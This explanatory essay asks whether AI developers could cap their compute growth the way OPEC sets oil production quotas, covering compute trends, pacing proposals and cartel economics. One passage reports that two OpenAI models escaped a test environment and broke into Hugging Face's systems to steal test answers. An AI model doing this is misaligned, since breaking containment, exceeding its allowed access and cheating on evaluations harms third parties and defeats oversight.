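# Could AI developers ration their own compute growth? What OPEC's production quotas suggest

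## What would an industry compute allowance be, and why compare it with OPEC?

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations, chips, or the electric power the chips draw. A compute allowance would be the amount by which one developer may increase its compute in a given period under an agreed limit. Governments could set this limit, or the developers could set it themselves through a consortium, a body that fixes a total for all its members and divides it among them.

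Nobody has formed such a consortium, but oil producers have run something similar for decades. In 1982, OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, began setting a ceiling on its members' combined output and assigning each member a quota, the most it may produce in a given period. The comparison is imperfect because OPEC's members are states that hold back oil to support its price, whereas AI developers would be companies holding back compute to gain time for safety work. Still, OPEC offers a long, well-documented record of producers trying to ration themselves, which AI lacks.

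### Why developers want more compute, and how fast they add it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. It uses compute for research experiments, training runs, and inference, which means running finished models for users. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference.

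Developers have reason to expand compute for both training and inference. Training with more compute has consistently given them better models, and customers pay for inference. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and the company looked for chips wherever it could find them. It rented one whole data center and part of another from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that this is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

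The computing power used in the largest training runs is growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training rises about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison), roughly three times the total a year earlier. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

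OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its own capacity over time. Its data centers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew even more, by about 17-fold according to Epoch AI. Epoch's central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These estimates have wide margins of error. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google splits its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and other uses.

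OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a limit on ownership would barely affect them. An allowance would have to cover all the compute a developer uses, whether owned or rented. Growth may also slow without any agreement. The leading developers have so far grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they can no longer do that, Epoch AI argues, quadrupling their compute every year would require capital spending to more than double annually from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. A limit that looks strict against the plans of 2026 might therefore not constrain anyone a few years later.

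### Where the idea of limiting growth comes from

Compute is attractive to limit because it is physical and scarce. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which anyone who wants restraint could put pressure on.

The simplest proposal of this kind, from 2023, was called the "0.2 OOMs/year target". An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, compute grows by about 58% annually, doubles every 18 months and takes five years to increase tenfold. At the current rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, frontier training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months.

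The proposal applied this rate to training runs from 2020 until 2050. No model trained in year Y was to use more than 10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) operations, which gives 10^24 for 2022 and a little over 6 × 10^24 for 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already exceeded the limit when the proposal appeared, so the target would have ruled out training any model with more compute than GPT-4 until 2029. The proposal had no enforcement body. Like the 2°C climate target it was modeled on, it offered a number for governments and companies to support before they agreed on how to meet it.

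Each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power every year since 2023. If training costs follow chip prices, an allowance that let the computing power used in a training run grow by 58% a year would let the cost of a run rise by only about 6% a year, compared with 3.5-fold a year now.

Critics raised an objection that also applies to every later scheme. Chips keep improving and accumulating under the limit, so the gap between the compute that exists and the compute anyone may put into a single model widens every year. The critics called this gap a compute overhang, and whoever breaks the limit first can use it to leap far ahead. Some wanted the limit to rise a little faster than hardware improves, so that the gap would slowly close. Others worried that better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, and suggested adjusting the limit according to how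 models score on a basket of tests. An allowance on a developer's whole stock of compute would answer part of the overhang objection, because members would not acquire the extra chips, although somebody else might.

The 2026 proposals come from much closer to the industry and have less to do with compute. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists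 of OpenAI and Meta.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the workers' complaint that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that their text does not call for a stop or a pause, and it contains no compute cap either. The reasoning behind it is still relevant to a consortium. Experts told Nolan that no single company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground.

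In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed a three-step plan. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it much as employees do, which Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledges that the steps need not happen strictly in this order, and that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

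The coordination between companies is the part that resembles a producers' agreement. But as Amodei outlines it, this coordination would limit the rate of progress, with no figure for compute. Pacing in this sense means that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm it. It does not require halting training or technical progress, and a company could in principle meet the standard while tripling its number of chips.

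*How to pace the US frontier*, a menu of options that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026, deals more directly with compute. One option would require every frontier company to spend at least, say, 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. This would restrict how a company uses its compute but not how much it acquires. Limiting the supply of compute appears only in a longer list of possible targets. The group assumes that the US government would enforce the options, although it thinks coordination between companies might be enough for some of them.

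The nearest thing to a call for a consortium came from politicians. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the frontier laboratories to immediately agree on and set up their own pacing framework.

The only outright compute cap among these is the one from 2023, which covered single training runs and was addressed to humanity at large. None of them describes a group of developers that sets a total for its members' compute and divides it among them. That design is an extrapolation. It would be harder to agree on shares of a total, because a larger share for one company leaves less for the others, while a ceiling on each training run or a minimum percentage for safety research is the same for everyone. But a limit on all of a developer's compute would also restrain activities that a cap on single training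 runs leaves open, such as running many more training experiments or using many more copies of existing models for AI research.

### How OPEC works

The governments of Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded OPEC in Baghdad in September 1960, and it adopted quotas more than twenty years later. Under its statute (OPEC, 2012), the highest authority is the Conference, a meeting of delegations from all the members. Each full member has one vote, so Saudi Arabia's counts the same as Gabon's, and all full members must agree to any decision that isn't procedural. A resolution normally takes effect 30 days after the meeting, and a member can still object during that time.

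Roeben describes how OPEC sets quotas in *What drives OPEC production policy?*, a 2023 article on energy law. The OPEC Conference sets total production based on expected demand, then divides it among members according to their reserves, capacity and output. Each government then passes its quota on to its national oil company. The quotas are not legally binding.

OPEC also cannot fine a member that produces too much. Its statute has no penalty clause, only an undertaking by the members to fulfil their obligations "in good faith". The one explicit rule against undermining OPEC decisions concerns oil companies. If a company punishes one member over a decision, the other members may not accept favors that the company offers them to undermine it. Members can also leave easily. Under the 2012 text of the statute, a notice of withdrawal takes effect at the start of the next calendar year. But *UAE's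 exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), records that the United Arab Emirates announced its departure on 28 April 2026 and was out on 1 May.

OPEC has also had to expand its cooperation with other producers to stay influential. By 2016 rising American shale oil output had driven prices down sharply, and OPEC signed an agreement with ten other producers, of which Russia was by far the most important, forming the alliance known as OPEC+. OPEC alone accounted for 38% of world oil production in 2022, and OPEC+ as a whole for 59%, according to EIA's *What is OPEC+ and how is it different from OPEC?* (2023). OPEC's own share had fallen to 35% by 2025, and would have been about 31% without the Emirates, according to The Tribune's *OPEC's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%*. The alliance still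 sets output targets. On 1 November 2026 seven of its members, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, agreed to leave theirs unchanged for December, according to Enerdata's *OPEC+ maintains crude oil production targets for December 2026* (2026).

### Four tasks and five developers

Any body that runs quotas has to set a total, divide it among the members, check whether each member keeps to its share, and respond when one does not. OPEC's statute requires unanimous agreement to set and divide the total, but it provides no inspectors or penalties. By contrast, the AI proposals of 2026 cover checking in considerable detail, with evaluators and auditors inside the companies, but cover how to divide the total in much less.

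In an invented example, five developers, A to E, hold a total of 300 units of compute, and each plans to triple its holding within a year.

| Developer | Holds now | Plans to hold in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 300 |
| B | 80 | 240 |
| C | 60 | 180 |
| D | 40 | 120 |
| E | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 300 | 900 |

They form a consortium, and the consortium decides that the total may only double, to 600.

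The example's figures are simple but plausible. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's grew faster. The real developers are closer together in size than the invented ones. If OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is set at 100, Epoch AI's central estimates put DeepMind at 91, Anthropic at 68, Meta at 57 and SpaceXAI at 35. Doubling in a year is a fairly generous limit. A limit of 58% growth, the rate that the 2023 proposal set for training runs, would hold the five invented developers to a total of about 475 units.

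An oil quota limits how many barrels a country pumps each day, and a country that pumps too much in May can make up for it by pumping less in June. Compute, however, accumulates, because chips that a developer installed last year are still running this year. An allowance therefore has to limit how much compute developers add. In the example, the five developers had planned to add 600 units in total, and the agreement allows 300.

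## What makes a quota agreement hold or break down?

A cartel is a group of producers that agrees to restrict output or fix prices, and economists have long argued over why some cartels last for decades while others collapse within months. Dale Osborne's 1976 article "Cartel Problems" set out the main difficulties: setting total output, dividing it among members, checking that they comply, enforcing the agreement, and dealing with competition from outsiders. *Why Not A Wheat Cartel?* (Chambers and Woolverton, 1979) applied his analysis to grain exporters.

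Members can't easily agree on total output without also agreeing on how to divide it. They want a set of outputs at which none of them can earn more without another earning less, but many sets meet that condition, and they differ in who gets most of the profit. Once the members have settled on one, each has a reason to exceed its quota, because it keeps all the revenue from its extra sales while the lower price hurts all the members.

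### The temptation to cheat, in numbers

Suppose five equal producers sell oil at a price of P = 110 − Q, where Q is their total output, and each unit costs 10 to produce. Their combined profit is (100 − Q) × Q, which is highest when Q is 50, so they give each member a quota of 10 units. The price is then 60, and each member makes a profit of (60 − 10) × 10 = 500.

Suppose one member cheats while the other four stay at 10 units each. If the cheat makes q units, the price is 70 − q and its profit is (60 − q) × q, which reaches a maximum of 900 at 30 units. The price then drops to 40, so the other four earn 300 each, and the group's total profit falls from 2,500 to 2,100.

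If the agreement collapses, each producer chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the others produce. With five equal producers, output settles at about 16.7 units each, the price falls to about 26.7, and each producer earns about 278.

| Situation | Output of each member | Price | Profit of each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps to the quota | 10 | 60 | 500 |
| One member cheats | 30 for the cheat, 10 for the others | 40 | 900 for the cheat, 300 for the others |
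| The agreement collapses | 16.7 | 26.7 | 278 |

If the five producers dealt with each other only once, all of them would break the agreement. They hold back only because they will meet again. Suppose that the others respond to any cheating by abandoning the agreement for good, starting in the next period. Let δ be the weight that a producer puts on next period's profit compared with this period's, so that δ = 0.9 means a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. Keeping to the quota forever is worth:

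500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500 / (1 − δ)

Cheating brings in 900 now and 278 in every later period, which is worth:

900 + 278δ / (1 − δ)

Restraint pays at least as well as cheating when:

δ ≥ (900 − 500) / (900 − 278) ≈ 0.64

A member that cheats gains 400 once and then loses 222 in every later period, so a member that cares enough about those later losses will not cheat.

If a period is a year, a weight of 0.64 corresponds to an interest rate of about 56%. Few healthy companies discount the future that steeply, so discounting alone seems unlikely to break this agreement. But the weight also falls when members doubt the agreement will last. If a producer with a weight of 0.9 sees a 30% chance each year that the agreement will end anyway, its effective weight is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is below 0.64, so the producer will cheat, and such doubts can be enough to end the agreement.

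Slow detection has a similar effect. If cheating goes unseen for two periods, the cheat collects 900 twice before the agreement collapses. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.64, so the weight has to be at least 0.80. With three periods, it has to be at least 0.86. Expressed as a yearly interest rate, the limit drops from 56% to 25% and then to 16%, and a company short of cash could easily exceed 16%.

More members also make an agreement harder to sustain. In the same market, two producers would need a weight of 0.53 and ten would need 0.75, because each of the ten gets a smaller share of the group's profit and has more to gain by cheating.

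Unequal quotas can make restraint impossible. At a price of 60, each unit of quota is worth 50, so a member with fewer than about 5.6 units earns less than the 278 it would get after a collapse. That member would prefer the agreement to fail, however patient it is. OPEC has eased this problem by favoring its smaller producers. Griffin and Xiong's *The Incentive to Cheat* (1997) estimates members' payoffs and concludes that this bias weakens their incentive to cheat but doesn't remove it. It also finds that limited reserves make cheating considerably less attractive for oil producers in general.

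The example assumes that a producer can triple its output overnight. In *A Critique of Cartel Theory*, Ulen (1979) criticizes the standard theory for paying too little attention to capacity, change over time, new entrants and the cartel's own means of enforcement. If no producer can make more than 15 units, a cheat earns only 675, but a collapse is also milder, leaving each producer with 375. The required weight then falls from 0.64 to 0.58. The payoffs also assume that members restrict output to raise the price, which would not be the AI developers' aim.

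### Matching a cheat's output

Abandoning the agreement forever is a drastic response to one breach. Osborne proposed that the loyal members instead raise their own output enough to keep everyone's market share constant. A member that expects this has nothing to gain from cheating. One of the five producers would earn 675 by raising its output to 15 units if the others did nothing, but only 375 if they all matched it.

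Chambers and Woolverton argue that loyal members will usually want to carry out this threat, because they lose less by matching a breach than by tolerating it. In the five-producer example, this holds only for small breaches. When one member makes 11 units, each of the others earns 490 by keeping to its quota and 495 if they all match the breach. When it makes 15, each earns 450 by keeping to its quota and only 375 if they all match. A member planning a large breach might reasonably doubt that the others would match it.

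### Secret cheating and price wars without a cheat

All of these threats depend on the members knowing that someone has cheated. George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that policing a cartel is a problem of information. As Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out, he was describing markets in which companies can see how much their rivals sell but not the prices they charge. A seller can secretly offer a discount, and its rivals have to work out from sales figures whether it has done so.

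Sales also rise and fall by chance, so what looks like cheating may only be an unusual run of data (Clarke 1983). Stigler thought fixed market shares were probably the best defense against secret discounts, because a seller has no reason to lure extra customers it isn't allowed to keep. An output quota works the same way, but only if members can see each other's output.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the opposite case, in which producers see the market price but not each other's output. Suppose that demand in the example sometimes weakens without warning, so that the price becomes 90 − Q. If all five producers keep to their quotas, the price is 40. A single producer cheating in a normal period would also bring the price to 40, so the members cannot tell whether demand weakened or someone cheated.

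If members of a quota agreement always gave each other the benefit of the doubt when prices fell, any of them could cheat and blame weak demand. In Green and Porter's model, members instead treat any price below a certain level as a breach, stop restricting output for a fixed time, and then return to the agreement. This threat is enough to deter cheating, so every price war in the model starts because of weak demand. The members know that probably nobody has cheated, but they still have to carry out the threat, or it would no longer deter cheating.

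Such price wars are expensive. Ignoring the demand shocks, a producer with a weight of 0.9 would need to expect three periods of collapse before one period of cheating stopped being worthwhile. Each false alarm would then cost every member about 667 in lost profit, more than it earns in a period under the agreement. Levenstein and Suslow's encyclopedia entry *Cartels* explains that in James Friedman's earlier (1971) model, where members see cheating immediately, nobody cheats and the price war never happens. Cartels therefore have good reason to pay for better information.

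When prices repeatedly collapse and recover, Stigler's theory suggests that a cartel keeps failing and re-forming, while Green and Porter's suggests that one cartel is enforcing its rules.

### How long real cartels last, and what ends them

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews statistical studies of cartels from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and compares detailed case studies covering nineteen industries. Cartels lasted about five years on average, though averages in individual studies ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels broke up in less than a year, but in several of the samples between 12% and 37% lasted at least ten years. Railroad cartels in the American Midwest lasted an average of 1.7 years, while the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

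None of the samples is random, because prosecutors chose some of the cartels and historians chose others for their good records or unusually interesting histories. A cartel can also formally exist for years with little effect on prices. Levenstein and Suslow left out OPEC and other state-run cartels because governments have broader aims than profit and different ways of enforcing agreements, so their evidence may be a better guide to a consortium of AI companies than to OPEC itself.

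Cheating ended fewer cartels than the theory suggests. In the case studies, new competitors were the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of the fifty cartel episodes. Disputes over the terms of the agreement ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three. In the larger statistical studies, internal conflict accounts for more of the breakdowns, between 24% and 59%, but that category includes both cheating and open disagreement. These problems need different remedies, because better monitoring can expose a member that secretly exceeds its quota but can't settle an open demand for a larger share.

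Members often reopened the bargaining because conditions had changed. A division that suited everyone at signing may no longer suit a member whose costs have fallen. According to Levenstein and Suslow's survey, successful cartels could cope with predictable ups and downs in the economy, but unexpected shocks and rapid growth often destabilized them. A study of 151 British industries found that cartels were most common where demand grew moderately and rarer where it grew or shrank fast. Growth should in theory help, because it gives members more future profit to lose, but very fast growth also makes the future harder to predict and attracts new competitors. Frontier AI is an extreme case, with training compute growing fivefold a year.

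The evidence on the number of members is also less clear than the theory. Two American studies found that cartels with more members lasted longer. One explanation is that large cartels usually had a trade association to organize them and collect information, while small ones had to manage without one.

Some cartels also improved with practice. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade, largely without success, before forming a cartel in 1894 with better means of control. Another cartel they formed in 1906, backed by a stronger industry association, lasted fifty years. Other industries, such as sugar, formed cartels repeatedly without any clear improvement.

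### Compensation works better than punishment

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) looks more closely at how cartels organize themselves, using records on 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, longer than those in most earlier samples, though the authorities probably miss many that collapse quickly.

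The researchers estimated how various features of a cartel affected its risk of breaking up in any year. They separated cartels that the authorities had broken up from those that died a "natural death" because of cheating, competition from outsiders, or a member reporting the others in return for leniency.

Cartels with a compensation scheme, about a third of the sample, had 0.14 times the risk of natural death faced by cartels without one. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a company selling more than its quota had to slow down so that the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from them to make up the difference. Compensation removes most of the gain from overselling, whether the company cheated or had more customers than it expected. Green and Porter's producers cannot prove who is at fault, but members of a cartel with a compensation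 scheme can settle the account without doing so.

OPEC+ uses compensation cuts, in which a member that has overproduced promises to produce less later. Under a compute agreement, a developer that exceeded its allowance could add less in the next period or rent the excess to a member that was below its own allowance.

The 19% of cartels in the sample that retaliated against a member, by contrast, had about four times the risk of natural death. A member that earned too little to cover its interest payments also raised the risk, by a factor of about 3.4. This fits the worked example, since a company that may soon go bankrupt puts little weight on future profits. Monitoring had no measurable effect, but roughly 80% of the cartels exchanged information on sales, so there were few cartels without monitoring to compare them with.

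Many cartels put up with some cheating. The American Economic Association, in a summary of research on OPEC and other cartels, notes that cheating is common and often goes unpunished, contrary to the textbook models. Ulen quotes a nineteenth-century railroad president, John Murray Forbes: "We can stand a good deal of cheating better than competition." His claim holds in the example, where each of the five producers earns 500 if all keep to their quotas, 480 if all exceed them by 20%, and 278 if the agreement collapses.

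This does not show that punishment destroys cartels, because the cartels that punished their members were often already in trouble. Almost every cartel in the sample relied on the threat of retaliation, but the study counts only those that carried it out, and a threat that works does not have to be carried out. Levenstein and Suslow's later study finds that many of the cartels that punished members had basic disagreements about prices or how to divide the market. In a European cartel for insulated pipes, one producer refused the terms proposed by the industry leader, ABB. ABB reacted angrily, and prices in major markets fell by 20%, but the companies kept meeting and the cartel survived.

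The punishment result is also fragile because it is based on only about 15 cartels. When the researchers controlled for industry concentration, which they could do for 57 of the 81 cartels, the estimated risk fell from about 4 times to 2.5 times and was no longer statistically significant. The compensation result hardly changed.

Still, compensation schemes may help less than they appear to. Members have to trust each other to set one up, and cartels with more trust may last longer anyway. The data also record only whether a cartel ever had a scheme, and longer-lived cartels have more time to adopt one. This timing bias would make punishment look helpful too, so it cannot explain why cartels that punished their members broke up sooner.

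## How has OPEC divided its total, and how could developers divide theirs?

Open disputes over terms have broken up more cartels than secret cheating has, and OPEC's members have argued about their shares ever since they adopted quotas. They have never agreed on a lasting formula. They have based each new division on the previous one, and each member has argued for whatever measure would give it a larger share.

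### Eight criteria and no formula

In 1986, after four years of quotas, OPEC tried to find a formula that all its members would consider fair. The engineer Rafael Sandrea describes the attempt in *OPEC's challenge* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003). The members named eight criteria, and each met an objection. The last column of the table adds a rough counterpart for AI developers, inferred from the oil case.

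| Criterion | Objection among OPEC's members | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Many countries keep them secret, and a discovery could suddenly change everyone's share | Chips and data centers under contract but not yet running |
| Production capacity | Favors countries rich enough to maintain idle wells | Compute that a developer could switch on at short notice |
| Past output | Encourages members to pump more when demand is high | Compute used in a reference year |
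| Domestic oil consumption | Figures are hard to obtain | Compute needed to serve existing customers |
| Production costs | Hard to treat uniformly | Cost of chips and power |
| Dependence on oil exports | Would give everyone a similar quota | Share of revenue that comes from AI |
| Population | Populous countries could get more than they can pump | Number of users |
| External debt | Rewards financial mismanagement | Debt taken on to build data centers |

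The members agreed that capacity sets a practical upper limit on a quota, but they couldn't agree on how much weight to give each criterion. *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988), an article in the oil industry newsletter MEES, reported that the search for a "scientific" formula had failed for this reason. The study it described, by John Gault and three colleagues, nevertheless found an implicit logic in the quotas OPEC set.

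If OPEC was following an unwritten formula, statistical analysis should recover it. Yahyai, in *Importance of variable's weights for OPEC Production Quotas Allocation*, used data from 1982 to 2002 to estimate how much weight six national characteristics had carried in setting quotas. The estimates changed depending on which years and how many characteristics he included, so the members probably bargained afresh each time.

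### Iran, Iraq and the first quotas

The table below gives some of the quotas listed in a statistical bulletin from OPEC (2022), in million barrels a day (mb/d).

| Member | Apr 1982 | Apr 1983 | Nov 1984 | Jul 1987 | Jan 1989 | Jan 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 7.15 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 4.34 | 4.52 | 5.38 |
| Iran | 1.20 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.64 | 3.14 |
| Iraq | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.54 | 2.64 | 3.14 |
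| Venezuela | 1.50 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.64 | 1.95 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.10 |

In 1982, Iran and Iraq were at war and had equal quotas. OPEC's ministers then approved a limit of 18.5 mb/d for 1983 but could not agree on how to divide it, as Time's *OPEC's failure to agree on quotas could bring it down* reported. In March 1983 they settled on a lower ceiling, which The Christian Science Monitor's *OPEC affirms spring pact but argues over violations* (1983) puts at 17.5 mb/d. Iran's quota doubled, while Iraq's stayed the same. To fit this increase under the ceiling, Saudi Arabia accepted no fixed quota and acted as swing producer, varying its own output to keep the group's total on target. The 5.00 in the table for Saudi Arabia is what remained of the ceiling after the other members' quotas.

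Iraq now had half of Iran's quota, and from mid-1986 it rejected the quota system. In December 1986 the other members agreed to cut production by an equal percentage. The Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Accord May Prove Too Complex to Implement* gives the cut as 7% of what they were then producing. Compared with their previous quotas, most of them lost about 5% and Iran lost under 3%. An equal percentage cut isn't neutral, because it preserves the existing division, which is what Iraq objected to.

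In November 1988, after the war had ended, Iraq won a quota of 2.64 mb/d, the same as Iran's and 71% higher than the one it had refused. Iran's quota rose by 11%, and those of the other eight members in OPEC's table rose by about 4% each. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Stops Squabbling, Agrees on Oil Price Boost*, eleven countries accepted smaller quotas to make this possible, but their quotas shrank only as shares of the total. Saudi Arabia's fell from 29% to 27% of the combined quotas of the ten members in the table, even though it grew in barrels.

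A rising total made this concession easier, since no member had to accept a lower number than before. Similarly, an AI consortium that allowed its members' combined compute to double could let a small developer catch up without taking chips from a large one, although the large one would still grow less than it wanted.

The next big change in shares resulted from a war. According to MERIP's *OPEC since the Gulf War* (1992), Iraq moved 30,000 troops to the Kuwaiti border in July 1990 and helped dictate OPEC's agreement. Iraq invaded Kuwait the following month, and both countries' oil left the market. Saudi Arabia raised its production to 8.5 mb/d, or 35% of OPEC's total.

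Before the war, the Saudis had insisted on a guaranteed quota of about 25%. In February 1992 they asked the other members to recognize 35% as their share of all future ceilings. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *OIL PRICES SLIDE IN RESPONSE TO OPEC'S NEW QUOTA*, they now believed quotas must follow sustainable capacity instead of past production. Iran and others gave them 35% for the time being but refused to make it permanent.

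Saudi Arabia expanded during the emergency and kept most of its gain afterward anyway. Its quota was 8.0 mb/d in March 1993, compared with 5.38 mb/d before the invasion. OPEC revised the shares once more that September. According to Oil & Gas Journal, it then left them alone for almost ten years because the negotiations had been so traumatic.

### Did members inflate their reserves to win quota?

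OPEC's declared oil reserves grew by 80% during the 1980s. Iraq, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Venezuela each roughly tripled theirs. Sandrea argues in Oil & Gas Journal that many countries raised their reserves on paper to strengthen their position in a quota system that might count reserves. He points out that OPEC's members reported almost five times the reserves that producers elsewhere needed to sustain the same output.

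The timing fits his explanation, because the revisions came in the decade when members began bargaining over shares. The high ratio of reserves to output is weaker evidence. Countries that agree to restrict production have little reason to drill more wells, so their reserves would be unusually large for their output even if reported honestly.

Some of the increase may also have been real. Foreign companies had estimated the reserves of many of these fields before governments nationalized them in the 1970s, and those estimates may have been cautious. Venezuela also began counting extra-heavy oil it had previously left out. These explanations fit the timing less well, since much of the increase came about a decade after nationalization.

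If countries did inflate their reserves to get larger quotas, most of them gained little. The UAE's share of the combined quotas of the ten members in OPEC's table fell from 6.6% in late 1984 to 5.5% in early 1990, and Venezuela's fell from 10.8% to 9.7%. Iraq's share nearly doubled, but Iraq had demanded equality with Iran and would probably have demanded it whatever its reserves were. Members could still have inflated their reserves to prepare for a formula that OPEC never adopted. Most likely, the prospect of quotas encouraged the revisions and an unknown part of the extra oil was real.

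A rule based on reserves would in any case give some members quotas far from what they produce. In 2021, Venezuela declared 24% of OPEC's reserves but pumped 2.4% of its oil, while Angola held 0.2% of the reserves and pumped 4.3% of the oil. Sandrea concluded that the reserve figures had become useless for setting quotas. An AI consortium would face the same problem if it based developers' shares on numbers they reported about themselves.

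### The fights over baselines

OPEC+ calculates quotas from baselines, which are reference levels of production. If all members cut by 10%, a country with a baseline of 3.0 mb/d may pump 2.7, and one with a baseline of 4.0 may pump 3.6. Members therefore argue about baselines even when they agree on the size of the cut. The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks* reports that the UAE and Iraq have expanded their capacity and want higher quotas, while African members' capacity has declined.

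In 2021, the UAE won a higher baseline after a long dispute with Saudi Arabia, according to bne IntelliNews' *UAE announces its withdrawal from OPEC* (2026). A table published by Connaissance des Énergies, a French energy website, shows that the UAE's baseline rose about 10%, from 3.168 to 3.5 mb/d, when the change took effect in May 2022. Saudi Arabia and Russia each went from 11 to 11.5 mb/d, Iraq and Kuwait each gained 0.15, and the other fifteen countries got no increase.

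A dispute with one member ended with higher baselines for five, which raised the group's combined baseline by 1.63 mb/d. Unless the members also agree to deeper cuts, settling a dispute this way lets them produce more. A consortium of AI developers could easily fall into the same habit of settling disputes by raising its total, and its limit would then constrain members less each year.

Angola had the opposite problem. Its baseline remained at 1.528 mb/d, but it had pumped only 1.124 mb/d in 2021. OPEC+ later reduced Angola's quota, and Angola left in 2024. Even unused quota can have value, because a country that gives it up will have to bargain to get it back if its production recovers.

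The UAE was dissatisfied with its quota long before the 2021 dispute. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Agrees on Quotas, Cut in Production* mentioned the country's continuing demand for a "dramatically higher quota". By 2026 the UAE said it could produce 4.85 mb/d, while its target for March was 3.41 mb/d, according to Halabi, Itayim and Calik of the energy news service Argus Media. It could therefore use only about 70% of its capacity under the target. Its national oil company had approved $150 billion of investment for 2026 to 2030, and it aimed to reach 5 mb/d by 2027, three years earlier than first planned.

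The UAE left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026 and took much of the group's spare capacity with it. Quotas alone don't explain the decision. Halabi and colleagues think the UAE wanted flexibility more than a higher quota. They note that OPEC+ had already raised the UAE's baseline several times and had agreed to reassess every member's capacity for 2027. The UAE had also fallen out with Saudi Arabia over Yemen, Sudan and relations with Israel, and the Iran war, which began in February, made the rift worse.

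The energy researcher Daniel Sternoff told Axios that the UAE felt the US, Israel and France had been better allies in the war than its neighbors (*UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production*). The UAE also had a commercial reason to leave. Jorge León, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, argues in JPT's *UAE To Exit OPEC After 60 Years, Citing New Market Reality* (2026) that demand for oil is close to its peak, which makes it riskier for low-cost producers to leave oil in the ground for later.

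The war had blocked most Gulf exports by then, so leaving OPEC brought the UAE hardly any extra sales at first. This suggests the UAE was thinking about the years after the war, when a quota would limit its sales again.

### The first independent capacity review

OPEC+ had hoped to settle such arguments by bringing in an outside consulting firm. On 30 November 2025 its ministers approved a plan for the firm to assess each country's maximum sustainable capacity, an agreement MEES (2025) called historic. The results would help set the baselines from January 2027. According to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025), the assessments would be annual, and the American firm chosen would not assess Russia, Iran or Venezuela, which were under sanctions.

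The firm was DeGolyer and MacNaughton. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026) reported that in mid-November 2026, OPEC's secretary-general praised the firm's review as the first "independent and objective process" for establishing members' capacity. By then, some members were disputing their results.

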